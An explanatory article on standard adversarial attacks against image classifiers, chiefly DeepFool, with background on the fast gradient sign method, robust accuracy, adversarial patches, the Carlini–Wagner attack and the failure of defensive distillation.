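# DeepFool, AutoAttack and adversarial patches: how the standard attacks on image classifiers work and what they measure

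## Adversarial examples and the three questions an attack can answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-studied cases are photographs, where a change too faint for a person to notice can switch a classifier's label from "whale" to "turtle". An attack is a procedure that constructs such inputs. Researchers run attacks on their own and each other's models to measure how robust those models are.

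Three attacks on image classifiers have become standard. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presented an algorithm that estimates the smallest change to an image that alters a model's answer. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced a printed sticker that makes a classifier err when placed anywhere in the scene. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a fixed test that counts how many images a model still classifies correctly when every pixel may change by a small amount.

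### From pixels to an answer

A digital image is a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

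The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "truck". The softmax converts them to probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4% (they sum to 101% because of rounding). The cross-entropy loss measures how bad this output is. It equals −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so here it is 0.35. If a change to the image moved the logits to 1, 1.5 and −1, the probability of "cat" would fall to 36%, the loss would rise to 1.02, and the model's answer would change to "dog".

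During training, an algorithm computes how the loss responds to each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker who wants to raise the loss can hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the pixels instead. This gives the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ for a loss J. It has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

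Each image is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its pixel values. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the top two classes tie. A perturbation is the difference between an adversarial example and the original image. To change the classifier's answer, it must move the image across the boundary.

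### The size of a perturbation

Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is its largest single entry, ignoring sign. In an image of only four numbers, the perturbation (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, 0.03) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.06 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03. The perturbation (0.06, 0, 0, 0) has the same ℓ2 norm but twice the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ limit therefore lets an attacker change every number in the image slightly, while an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker choose between many small changes and a few larger ones.

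The limit is called the budget, written ε. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets each value shift independently by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, may become anything from 112 to 128. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes this budget on CIFAR-10 as the most commonly reported setting of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is about 1.74.

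Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm faithfully measures what people see. The case for using them is that they make robustness a definite quantity, and that a small enough change in either norm should leave the picture's true class unchanged. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conceded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that limits on these norms match real threats poorly. They argued that a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, though one that succeeds under them may still fail under those conditions.

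### How researchers found adversarial examples, and made them cheap

Long before deep learning, spammers added characters to their emails to evade the classifiers that filtered them. In *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) trace the formal study of such evasion to work on spam filters. They credit Biggio and colleagues with the first gradient-based attack, which altered images of digits in ways a person could easily see.

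The surprise of Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, was how little change a deep network needed. They posed the search as an optimisation problem: for an image x and a chosen wrong label l, find the perturbation r of smallest ℓ2 norm such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Since nobody could solve this exactly for a deep network, they minimised a sum instead:

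c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large perturbations, and the second is small when the network assigns the label l. The method minimised their sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, and searched over the constant c, which balances the two terms, for the closest image with the wrong label. On AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, it produced images that the network labelled "ostrich", including pictures of quite different things. The average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

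Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with distortions of about 0.06 per pixel, while noise about fifteen times as large, which made the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified. The perturbations also carried over from one network to another. When the researchers enlarged perturbations built against one network to a size of 0.1, a second network trained on entirely different images misclassified 43% of the perturbed digits, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size.

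In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for adversarial examples and a much faster attack based on it. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the output moves by ε·m·n. This effect grows with the number of inputs, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an ε of 8/255 and weights of magnitude 0.01, the output moves by about 0.96. Random noise is much weaker because shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, typically moving the output by less than 0.02.

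For a deep network they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss at the image in question. The fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. Every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, this single step produced a 99.9% error rate in a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% in a stronger network of a type known as maxout. For a linear classifier with two classes (logistic regression), the formula gives the worst perturbation in the budget exactly. For deep networks it is an approximation, and later measurements count against the reasoning behind it: *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The attack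 works all the same, but "too linear" is not an adequate account of why.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later timed both methods on a CIFAR-10 network. The 2013 optimisation took more than 50 seconds per image, while the fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds. But the optimisation changed images by an average of only 2.4% of their ℓ2 length, whereas the faster method needed changes of 12% to make the network misclassify nine images in ten.

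Speed also made it practical to train a model on adversarial examples generated during training, a method called adversarial training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network this way, its error rate under the fast attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### What the attacker knows and wants

An error rate under attack means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, as both methods above require. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. An attacker without access to the weights can still use white-box methods by building adversarial examples on a substitute network and relying on them to fool the real one.

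Most evaluations of defences assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues appeal to the cryptographic principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a given budget also withstands every black-box attack within the same budget, but the reverse does not hold.

A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class, such as "ostrich", while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. To find the smallest untargeted perturbation with ten classes, an attacker can run nine targeted attacks, one for each wrong class, and keep the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner regard an ordinary untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate substitute for this procedure.

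### Minimum norm, robust accuracy and patches

*How small a change suffices?* For each image x there is a smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that the answer at x + r differs from the answer at x

A minimum-norm attack, such as DeepFool, estimates this distance image by image, and an average over many images describes the model.

*How many images does the model still classify correctly under an attack with a fixed budget?* The evaluator chooses a norm and a budget ε in advance, and the attack searches for a misclassified input within distance ε of each test image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. AutoAttack is used to measure robust accuracy, as is its best-known predecessor, projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and moves back within the budget whenever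 a step exceeds it.

Both numbers come from the same set of distances. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define a model's robust accuracy at ε as the share of images whose smallest adversarial perturbation is larger than ε, and plot it as a curve over all values of ε. Minimum-norm attacks trace the whole curve; a fixed-budget attack gives one point on it. The choice matters because the curves of two models can cross. Take two invented models and five test images, the first of which both models misclassify without any attack, so that its distance counts as 0:

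| | Distances for the five images (ℓ∞) | Mean distance | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (0.031) | Robust accuracy at 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.032 | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 0, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 | 0.026 | 80% | 0% |

Model A is more robust by mean distance, but model B has higher robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. At a slightly larger budget, model A has the higher robust accuracy.

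*What can a change confined to one region do?* An adversarial patch can take any pixel values inside a small area but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A single value can therefore move across the whole range from 0 to 1, about 32 times the 8/255 allowance. Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and a standard classifier labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put their sticker beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker was easy to see, but they argued that an attacker may have no reason to hide it, because many systems run with no person checking each input.

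Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A model trained to resist faint changes across the whole image may still fail when a bright sticker covers one corner. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack counts as breaking a defence only if it stays within the threat model the defence's designers stated. If the designers claimed robustness to perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 1.5, an attack that makes some other kind of change may be useful research, but it does not disprove their claim.

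### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Anyone can check a successful attack by feeding the altered image to the model, confirming that the answer is wrong and measuring the perturbation. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, since the attacker may have searched in the wrong place. The space of possible perturbations is too large to search exhaustively, and random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

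Any error in an attack's measurement therefore overstates the classifier's robustness. A minimum-norm attack returns a perturbation that works, but it may be much larger than the smallest one that would. The images still classified correctly after a fixed-budget attack may include some for which the attack missed a permitted perturbation that works, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Similarly, when one patch fails, a better one might succeed. The 17.9% error rate after adversarial training is a lower bound on the error that an attacker with that budget can cause.

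Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) formalise the argument in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They want to measure the worst loss anywhere within the budget, averaged over images. An evaluator replaces that worst case with the loss a particular attack finds, which cannot be higher. Ordinary test error has no such bias, because the error rate on a random sample of images is, on average, the true error rate. A weak attack can underestimate the worst loss by a wide margin. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the original style of evaluation with a budget of 8/255. A stronger attack by Uesato and colleagues, with the same budget, brought it below 10%. The defence had made adversarial examples harder to find but had removed few of them. A common cause is gradient masking, in which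 a model's gradients become useless to attackers although the model is no more robust.

If one attack succeeds on an image and another fails under the same threat model, the image is not robust. Evaluators can therefore run several attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. Adding an attack can lower the estimated robust accuracy but never raise it.

An attack's failure is some evidence of robustness if there is independent reason to think the attack would have succeeded on a vulnerable model. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a test for this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They keep all but the last layer of the defended network and sample points around a test image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge. They then train a new last layer to separate the two groups. The points at the edge are adversarial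 examples for the modified network by construction, so a competent attack ought to find one. They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. A failure means that the evaluation could not have distinguished a weak defence from a strong one, though the defence itself may still be strong.

Passing it does not prove robustness either, because an attack that finds the planted examples may still miss others. A lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no permitted perturbation changes the classifier's answer. The share of test images with such a proof is called the certified robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between that share and the lowest accuracy measured under any attack.

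## DeepFool, 2015: searching for the smallest perturbation

Before DeepFool, researchers who wanted to measure how far an image lay from a network's decision boundary could use either the slow optimisation of Szegedy and colleagues or the fast gradient sign method, which was quick but crude. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, designed DeepFool to find small perturbations quickly, so that researchers could routinely measure this distance. Their paper appeared online in November 2015 and in the proceedings of the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2016.

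For a linear model, a short formula gives the exact nearest point on the decision boundary. A deep network is not linear, but a linear model approximates it near a given image. DeepFool applies the formula to this approximation, moves the image to the resulting point, builds a new approximation there, and repeats until the network's classification changes.

### The exact answer for a linear model

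Take a model with two classes that computes a single number,

f(x) = w·x + b

where w·x is the weighted sum of the pixel values. The model answers with one class when f(x) is positive and with the other when f(x) is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. With two pixel values this is a straight line, and with more it is a flat surface called a hyperplane.

A perturbation r changes the output by w·r. To reach the boundary it must cancel the current output exactly:

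w·r = −f(x)

Many perturbations do this. To find the shortest, note that w·r can never be larger in size than ‖w‖·‖r‖, where ‖ ‖ stands for the ℓ2 norm (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Any perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖. Only a perturbation that runs parallel to w attains this minimum:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Geometrically, r is the perpendicular from the image to the boundary.

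Dividing by ‖w‖ makes the result independent of the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the weights and b by ten makes every output ten times larger but leaves the model's answers and its boundary unchanged. A large score alone is therefore not evidence that an image lies far from the boundary.

### Repeating the step on a curved boundary

In a network, f is curved, and the gradient ∇f(x) takes the place of w. For a small perturbation r,

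f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·r

Setting the right-hand side to zero and applying the linear formula gives DeepFool's step from the current point xᵢ:

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

The algorithm adds this step to the image and checks whether the sign of f has changed. If it has not, the algorithm computes the gradient at the new point and takes another step. Once the sign changes, it stops, and the perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

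The function f(x) = 4 − x², which has a boundary at x = 2, illustrates how the search can approach a boundary without crossing it. Starting from x = 3, the value of f is −5 and its slope is −6, so the first step leads to 2.167. The next two lead to 2.006 and 2.00001. The total change approaches 1, which is the true distance, but the point never crosses to the other side. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. This lengthens the perturbation by 2%, from about 1 to 1.02, and moves the point to 1.98, where f is positive.

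Starting from x = 1, the search overshoots. Here f is 3 and the slope is −2, so the step is 1.5 and the point lands at 2.5. There f is −2.25, so the sign has changed and the search stops. It returns a change of 1.5 (1.53 after the scaling), although a change of 1 would be enough. The step is too long because f falls more steeply between 1 and 2 than it does at 1, which the linear approximation ignores. One more step would have brought the point back to 2.05. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) name this early stop as a likely reason why DeepFool's perturbations on real networks are longer than they need to be.

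### Choosing among many classes

A classifier with more than two classes has a boundary between the current answer and each rival class. Write f_k for the logit of class k and f₀ for the logit of the class that the model gave the original image. For each rival k, DeepFool computes two quantities at the current point:

f'_k = f_k − f₀  and  w'_k = ∇f_k − ∇f₀

The first is the gap between the two scores. The second is the direction in which the rival gains on the original class fastest, and its length is the rate at which the gap closes along that direction. By the linear formula, the estimated distance to the boundary with rival k is

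|f'_k| / ‖w'_k‖

DeepFool selects the rival with the smallest estimated distance and steps to its boundary:

r = (|f'_k| / ‖w'_k‖²) w'_k

Suppose an image has two pixel values and its current class has two rivals, B and C. B trails the current class by 4, and its gradient difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so its estimated distance is 4/5 = 0.8. C trails by 3, but its gradient difference has length 2, so its estimated distance is 3/2 = 1.5. DeepFool selects B, although C's score is closer to that of the current class. The step is (4/25)·(3, 4) = (0.48, 0.64), which closes the gap exactly, since 3 × 0.48 + 4 × 0.64 = 4.

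If all the scores are linear, this rule gives the smallest perturbation for any number of classes. The region where the model's answer stays the same is then a polyhedron, with one flat face for each rival class that borders it. A perturbation must leave the polyhedron to change the answer, and the shortest way out is straight to the nearest face.

For a network the faces are curved, so DeepFool recomputes all the gaps and gradients after every step, and the nearest rival class may change along the way. The search stops as soon as the network's predicted class changes, so an attacker cannot use the unmodified algorithm to obtain a chosen wrong class. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) lists DeepFool as an untargeted attack only.

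DeepFool estimates how far an image must be moved to change the model's prediction. This equals the distance to an error only if the model classifies the original image correctly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that an image the model already misclassifies needs no perturbation, and that pushing it across the nearest boundary might correct the mistake.

### The step for the ℓ∞ norm

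The choice of norm enters the derivation only through the inequality that limits w·r. For the ℓ∞ norm, the corresponding limit comes from Hölder's inequality:

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖r‖∞

Here ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. The estimated distance to rival k becomes |f'_k| / ‖w'_k‖₁, and the step is

r = (|f'_k| / ‖w'_k‖₁) sign(w'_k)

Every pixel value now moves by the same amount, up or down. For rival B, the ℓ1 norm of (3, 4) is 7, so both values rise by 4/7, or about 0.57. This is smaller than the largest entry of the ℓ2 step, 0.64, but the perturbation's Euclidean length is slightly greater (0.81 against 0.80).

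The nearest rival can depend on the norm. If we add a rival D with a gap of 3.5 and a gradient difference of (5, 0), its ℓ2 distance is 0.7, which makes it nearer than B. In the ℓ∞ norm, D's distance is still 0.7, but B's is only 0.57, so B is nearer.

Like the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool's ℓ∞ step multiplies a constant by the signs of a gradient. In the fast gradient sign method, the user chooses this constant, ε, in advance for all images, while DeepFool computes a value for each image from the score gap and the gradient, then corrects it with further steps.

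### Newton's method and the missing guarantee

In one dimension, DeepFool's step is −f(x)/f′(x), the same step as in Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. An image has thousands of pixel values, so the single equation f(x) = 0 has infinitely many solutions. The linear approximation at each point also has infinitely many, and DeepFool takes the one closest to the current point.

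Walker and Watson (1990), in *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems*, call this version of Newton's method the normal flow algorithm. Each step is perpendicular to the surface on which the function keeps its current value. They proved that the algorithm converges to a zero of the function if the function's value at the starting point is close enough to zero, the derivative changes smoothly, and no direction of the output becomes too insensitive to the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cite this analysis for the convergence of their two-class algorithm.

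The theorem guarantees a point on the boundary but does not specify which one. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, derive the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps for one equation in many unknowns. They note that the solution may not be the closest one to the starting point, and they leave an algorithm for finding the closest one to future research.

A two-variable example shows how the search can reach the boundary without finding the nearest point on it. Let f(x, y) = 1 − xy and start from (1, 0), where f is 1. The gradient there is (0, −1), so the step is (0, 1), which leads to (1, 1). This point is exactly on the boundary, at a distance of 1 from the start. But (1.38, 0.72) is also on the boundary, to within rounding, and is only 0.82 from the start.

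The shortest path from a point to a smooth boundary always meets it at a right angle. DeepFool's step in this example meets the boundary at 45 degrees because it follows the gradient at its starting point rather than the gradient at the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove convergence to the boundary under conditions on the gradient, but note that their result also doesn't determine this angle.

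Having many classes adds another source of error, because at each step the algorithm moves toward the rival class whose boundary appears nearest. A boundary that appears far away at the start may curve close to the image somewhere else. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their procedure greedy and write that it is "not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation".

The distance DeepFool finds is therefore an upper bound on the smallest distance. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, use it this way because computing the exact distance for a deep network is generally intractable. Later researchers measured how loose the bound is, and Croce and Hein developed a more accurate attack that uses the same linear approximation but also pulls the search back towards the original image.

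### From the formula to working code

The published algorithm has almost nothing to tune. It requires no ε chosen in advance and, unlike the method of Szegedy and colleagues, no constant to balance the size of the perturbation against the loss. But the formulas leave several implementation details open, so two programs called DeepFool can return different results.

Each step of DeepFool needs a gradient for every class it considers, and each gradient takes a separate backward pass through the network. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test classifiers, has 1,000 classes in its standard version. By default, CleverHans, a software library of attacks, considers only the ten classes with the highest scores. This saves a great deal of time but can miss the nearest boundary, because a class with a lower score may have a closer boundary, as happened with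 rivals B and C.

Implementations also differ in what they do when the search does not end. The published algorithm continues until the network's answer changes, and the run from x = 3 shows that, with exact arithmetic, this may never happen. CleverHans stops after 50 steps by default. It also adds 0.00001 to each score gap, so that no step shrinks to zero, and applies the factor of 1.02 once, at the end. *deepfool.py*, an independent implementation on GitHub, applies the factor after every step, before it checks the network's answer. In the run from x = 3, this version crosses the boundary on its third step. When the attack failed in their experiments, Mickisch and colleagues added random noise to the image and reran the attack until it succeeded.

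The formulas also ignore the limits on pixel values. Suppose the image in the earlier example is (0.5, 0.5). The step of (0.48, 0.64) leads to (0.98, 1.14), but no pixel value may exceed 1. CleverHans clips the result to (0.98, 1), which closes only 3.44 of the gap of 4, so the search has to continue. Croce and Hein's later attack accounts for the limits when it computes the step, so it would have moved the first value further to make up part of the difference. *deepfool.py* does not clip at all and may return an image with impossible pixel values.

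Finally, both programs work on logits, not probabilities. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the decision boundary is the same either way, but the linear approximation changes. Suppose two logits differ by 4 and the gap closes by exactly 1 for each unit of distance. The step computed from the logits is 4, which is correct. Using probabilities gives a step of about 27, because small changes in the logits barely change probabilities near 0 or 1, so the slope of their difference is tiny.

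Papernot and colleagues cite such differences as a reason for maintaining a reference library. When each laboratory writes its own attack, a good robustness figure may be due to a weak implementation of the attack rather than a robust model.

### The robustness measure and the 2015 comparison

To describe a whole model with one number, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the length of each perturbation by the length of its image and average over the test set D:

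ρ̂ = (1/|D|) Σ ‖r̂(x)‖ / ‖x‖

Here r̂ is DeepFool's estimate of the smallest perturbation. An average ratio of 0.02 between the ℓ2 norms of r̂ and the image means that, on average, a perturbation 2% the size of the image was enough to change the classifier's prediction.

The division makes datasets with different image sizes easier to compare, but it also makes the measure depend on brightness. For example, a CIFAR-10-sized image with every value at 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, so a perturbation of length 0.5 is 1.8% of the image's length. If every value is 0.1 instead, the image has a length of about 5.5, and the same perturbation is 9%.

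The researchers tested six networks on three datasets. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they trained a small fully connected network and LeNet, an early convolutional design. For CIFAR-10, they trained a version of LeNet and a stronger design called Network in Network. For ImageNet, they used CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, which others had already trained. The percentages in the following table are the average size of the perturbation relative to the image, and the times are for one image.

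| Network and dataset | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 20% in 0.11 s | 100% in 0.02 s | 25% in over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 11% in 0.05 s | 39% in 0.01 s | 12% in over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 2.3% in 1.1 s | 12% in 0.18 s | 2.4% in over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 3.0% in 0.22 s | 13% in 0.05 s | 3.9% in over 7 s |
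| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.27% in 0.51 s | 3.5% in 0.05 s | not tested |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.19% in 0.80 s | 4.7% in 0.08 s | not tested |

The times for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from a 2015 laptop, and those for ImageNet from a graphics card, so they are comparable within a row but not down a column. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. It was more than thirty times as fast as the method of Szegedy and colleagues on every network where both were tested, and its perturbations were slightly smaller. Since both methods give upper bounds on the smallest perturbation, the smaller average is closer to the true minimum.

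The fast gradient sign method's perturbations were 3.5 to 25 times as large as DeepFool's. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers ran the method. They chose the smallest ε at which the network misclassified 90% of the images and applied it to all of them, so an image right beside the boundary received as large a perturbation as one much further away. On LeNet with MNIST digits, reaching 90% required a perturbation with a norm as large as the image's own. On some datasets, no ε made the network misclassify every image.

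Measuring perturbations in the ℓ2 norm also put the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage. The method changes every pixel value by the same amount, which suits the ℓ∞ norm but adds unnecessary ℓ2 length by changing pixels that hardly affect the classifier's output. On a linear model with normally distributed weights, the perturbation is only about 25% longer than it needs to be, so the norm alone would explain little of a fivefold gap unless the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels.

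According to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, these were the first quantitative measurements of robustness for the ImageNet networks. On average, a perturbation with about one five-hundredth of the image's Euclidean length changed GoogLeNet's answer. The table also shows that a more accurate network is not necessarily more robust. GoogLeNet made fewer errors than CaffeNet, and Network in Network made about half as many as LeNet on CIFAR-10, yet in both pairs DeepFool found smaller perturbations for the more accurate network. Six networks are too few to establish a trend, and since each distance is an upper bound, a small difference between two networks could reflect how well DeepFool searched each one.

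### Training on DeepFool's examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then asked whether more precise adversarial examples also make better training data. They trained each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set), at half the previous learning rate. One run used only DeepFool's adversarial examples, another used only fast-gradient ones, and a third used the original images. They generated the adversarial examples once and did not update them as the network changed.

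Training on DeepFool's examples raised the average distance to the boundary by about 50% for the MNIST networks and about 40% for Network in Network. Training on fast-gradient examples could lower it.

They suspected that the fast-gradient perturbations were too large. To test this, they trained a network on DeepFool's perturbations multiplied by 1, 2 or 3. The larger the factor, the less robust the network became. They illustrate the cause with a handwritten "1" that the network takes for a "7". As the factor grows, people also find the altered image harder to recognise as a "1", so training a network to call it a "1" teaches it something false.

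Test error on ordinary images fits this explanation. For Network in Network, it was 11.5% after further training on clean images and 21.2% after training on fast-gradient examples. With DeepFool's examples, it was 11.2% in the conference version of the paper and 12.6% in another version, which reports the error after the first additional epoch. Both figures are close to the clean-image result. On the other three networks, DeepFool's examples slightly reduced the error. Fast-gradient examples raised it from 1% to 4.4% and from 1.7% to 4.9% on the two MNIST networks, and from 22.6% to 28.6% for LeNet on CIFAR-10.

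These results seem to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who reported that training with the fast gradient sign method reduced test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to the training set-up. Goodfellow and colleagues used a modified loss function, whereas the Lausanne experiments replaced the whole training set with perturbed images. The Lausanne results are therefore good evidence against training only on oversized perturbations, but they are weak evidence about whether adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method is harmful in general.

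The gains in robustness are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers measured them with DeepFool, the same attack that had generated the training examples. If training had only made linear approximations of the network's scores less accurate, DeepFool would have found longer perturbations, and the network would have appeared more robust than it was. Testing with a second, unrelated attack would have helped to distinguish this effect from a real gain in robustness.

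### How a crude attack misjudged training

The last experiment tested whether the choice of attack could change a conclusion about training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained Network in Network further on fast-gradient examples, this time with the learning rate cut by 90%. After each additional epoch, they measured its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, then divided each result by the same attack's result for the original network.

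By DeepFool's measure, the network became less robust in the first additional epoch. The fast gradient sign method, a cruder attack, did not detect this loss and overstated the benefit of the training over the whole run.

DeepFool's figures are also upper bounds, but they are enough to show the problem here. If the fast gradient sign method had overestimated every distance by the same factor, dividing by the original network's result would have cancelled the error, and the two curves would have agreed. They did not, so the size of at least one attack's error changed as the network trained. A researcher therefore cannot assume that an inaccurate attack will still rank two versions of a model correctly.

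## Fixed budgets and defences that failed, 2016 to 2019

A defence can increase the distances that DeepFool reports either by moving the decision boundary away from the images or by disrupting the search for that boundary. Many defences published in these years disrupted the search, usually without their designers noticing. Over the same period, researchers largely stopped reporting average distances and began to report robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

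### The Carlini and Wagner attack

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner went back to the optimisation of Szegedy and colleagues and rebuilt it. For an image x and a chosen wrong class t, their ℓ2 attack looks for the perturbation r that minimises

‖r‖² + c · f(x + r), where f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), 0)

and z stands for the logits. The function f measures how far class t trails the leading class. If the logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "truck", and the target is "dog", then f is 1. Once "dog" leads, f is 0 and only the length of r remains to be reduced, so the optimiser pulls the image back towards the boundary.

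If the constant c is too small, the optimiser hardly changes the image, and if it is too large, the optimiser moves quickly to the target class without keeping the perturbation small. The attack therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works. A suitable c is easier to find with logits than with probabilities. Carlini and Wagner measured the gradient of a probability-based loss at about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example, so no single c suited the whole search. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise over w, which can take any value.

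They compared this attack with their own implementation of DeepFool. The average ℓ2 perturbation was 1.36 against DeepFool's 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. The new attack's CIFAR-10 average is slightly low because the network misclassified a fifth of the images before any attack, and these count as needing no change. Excluding them would raise the average only to about 0.21. The new attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

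### Defensive distillation

The attack's first important target was defensive distillation, whose designers had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. A first network trains at a high temperature and assigns probabilities to the training images. A second network with the same architecture learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The second network then classifies new images at temperature 1.

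Because training divided the logits by T, the second network learns logits about T times as large. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. If the top class's logit leads its rival's by 5 in an ordinary network, the rival's probability is about 0.7%. With a lead 100 times as large, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it makes no progress.

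Multiplying every logit by 100 does not move the decision boundary, so the adversarial examples still existed. DeepFool failed only because it worked on the probabilities; when it works on the logits, their scale does not affect its steps.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first broke the defence by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other small changes to an existing attack. On MNIST, this produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images. Their new attack then succeeded on every image they tried. It needed somewhat larger perturbations than on ordinary networks, averaging 1.7 on MNIST and 0.36 on CIFAR-10, so distillation may have had a real effect, but one much smaller than its designers had reported.

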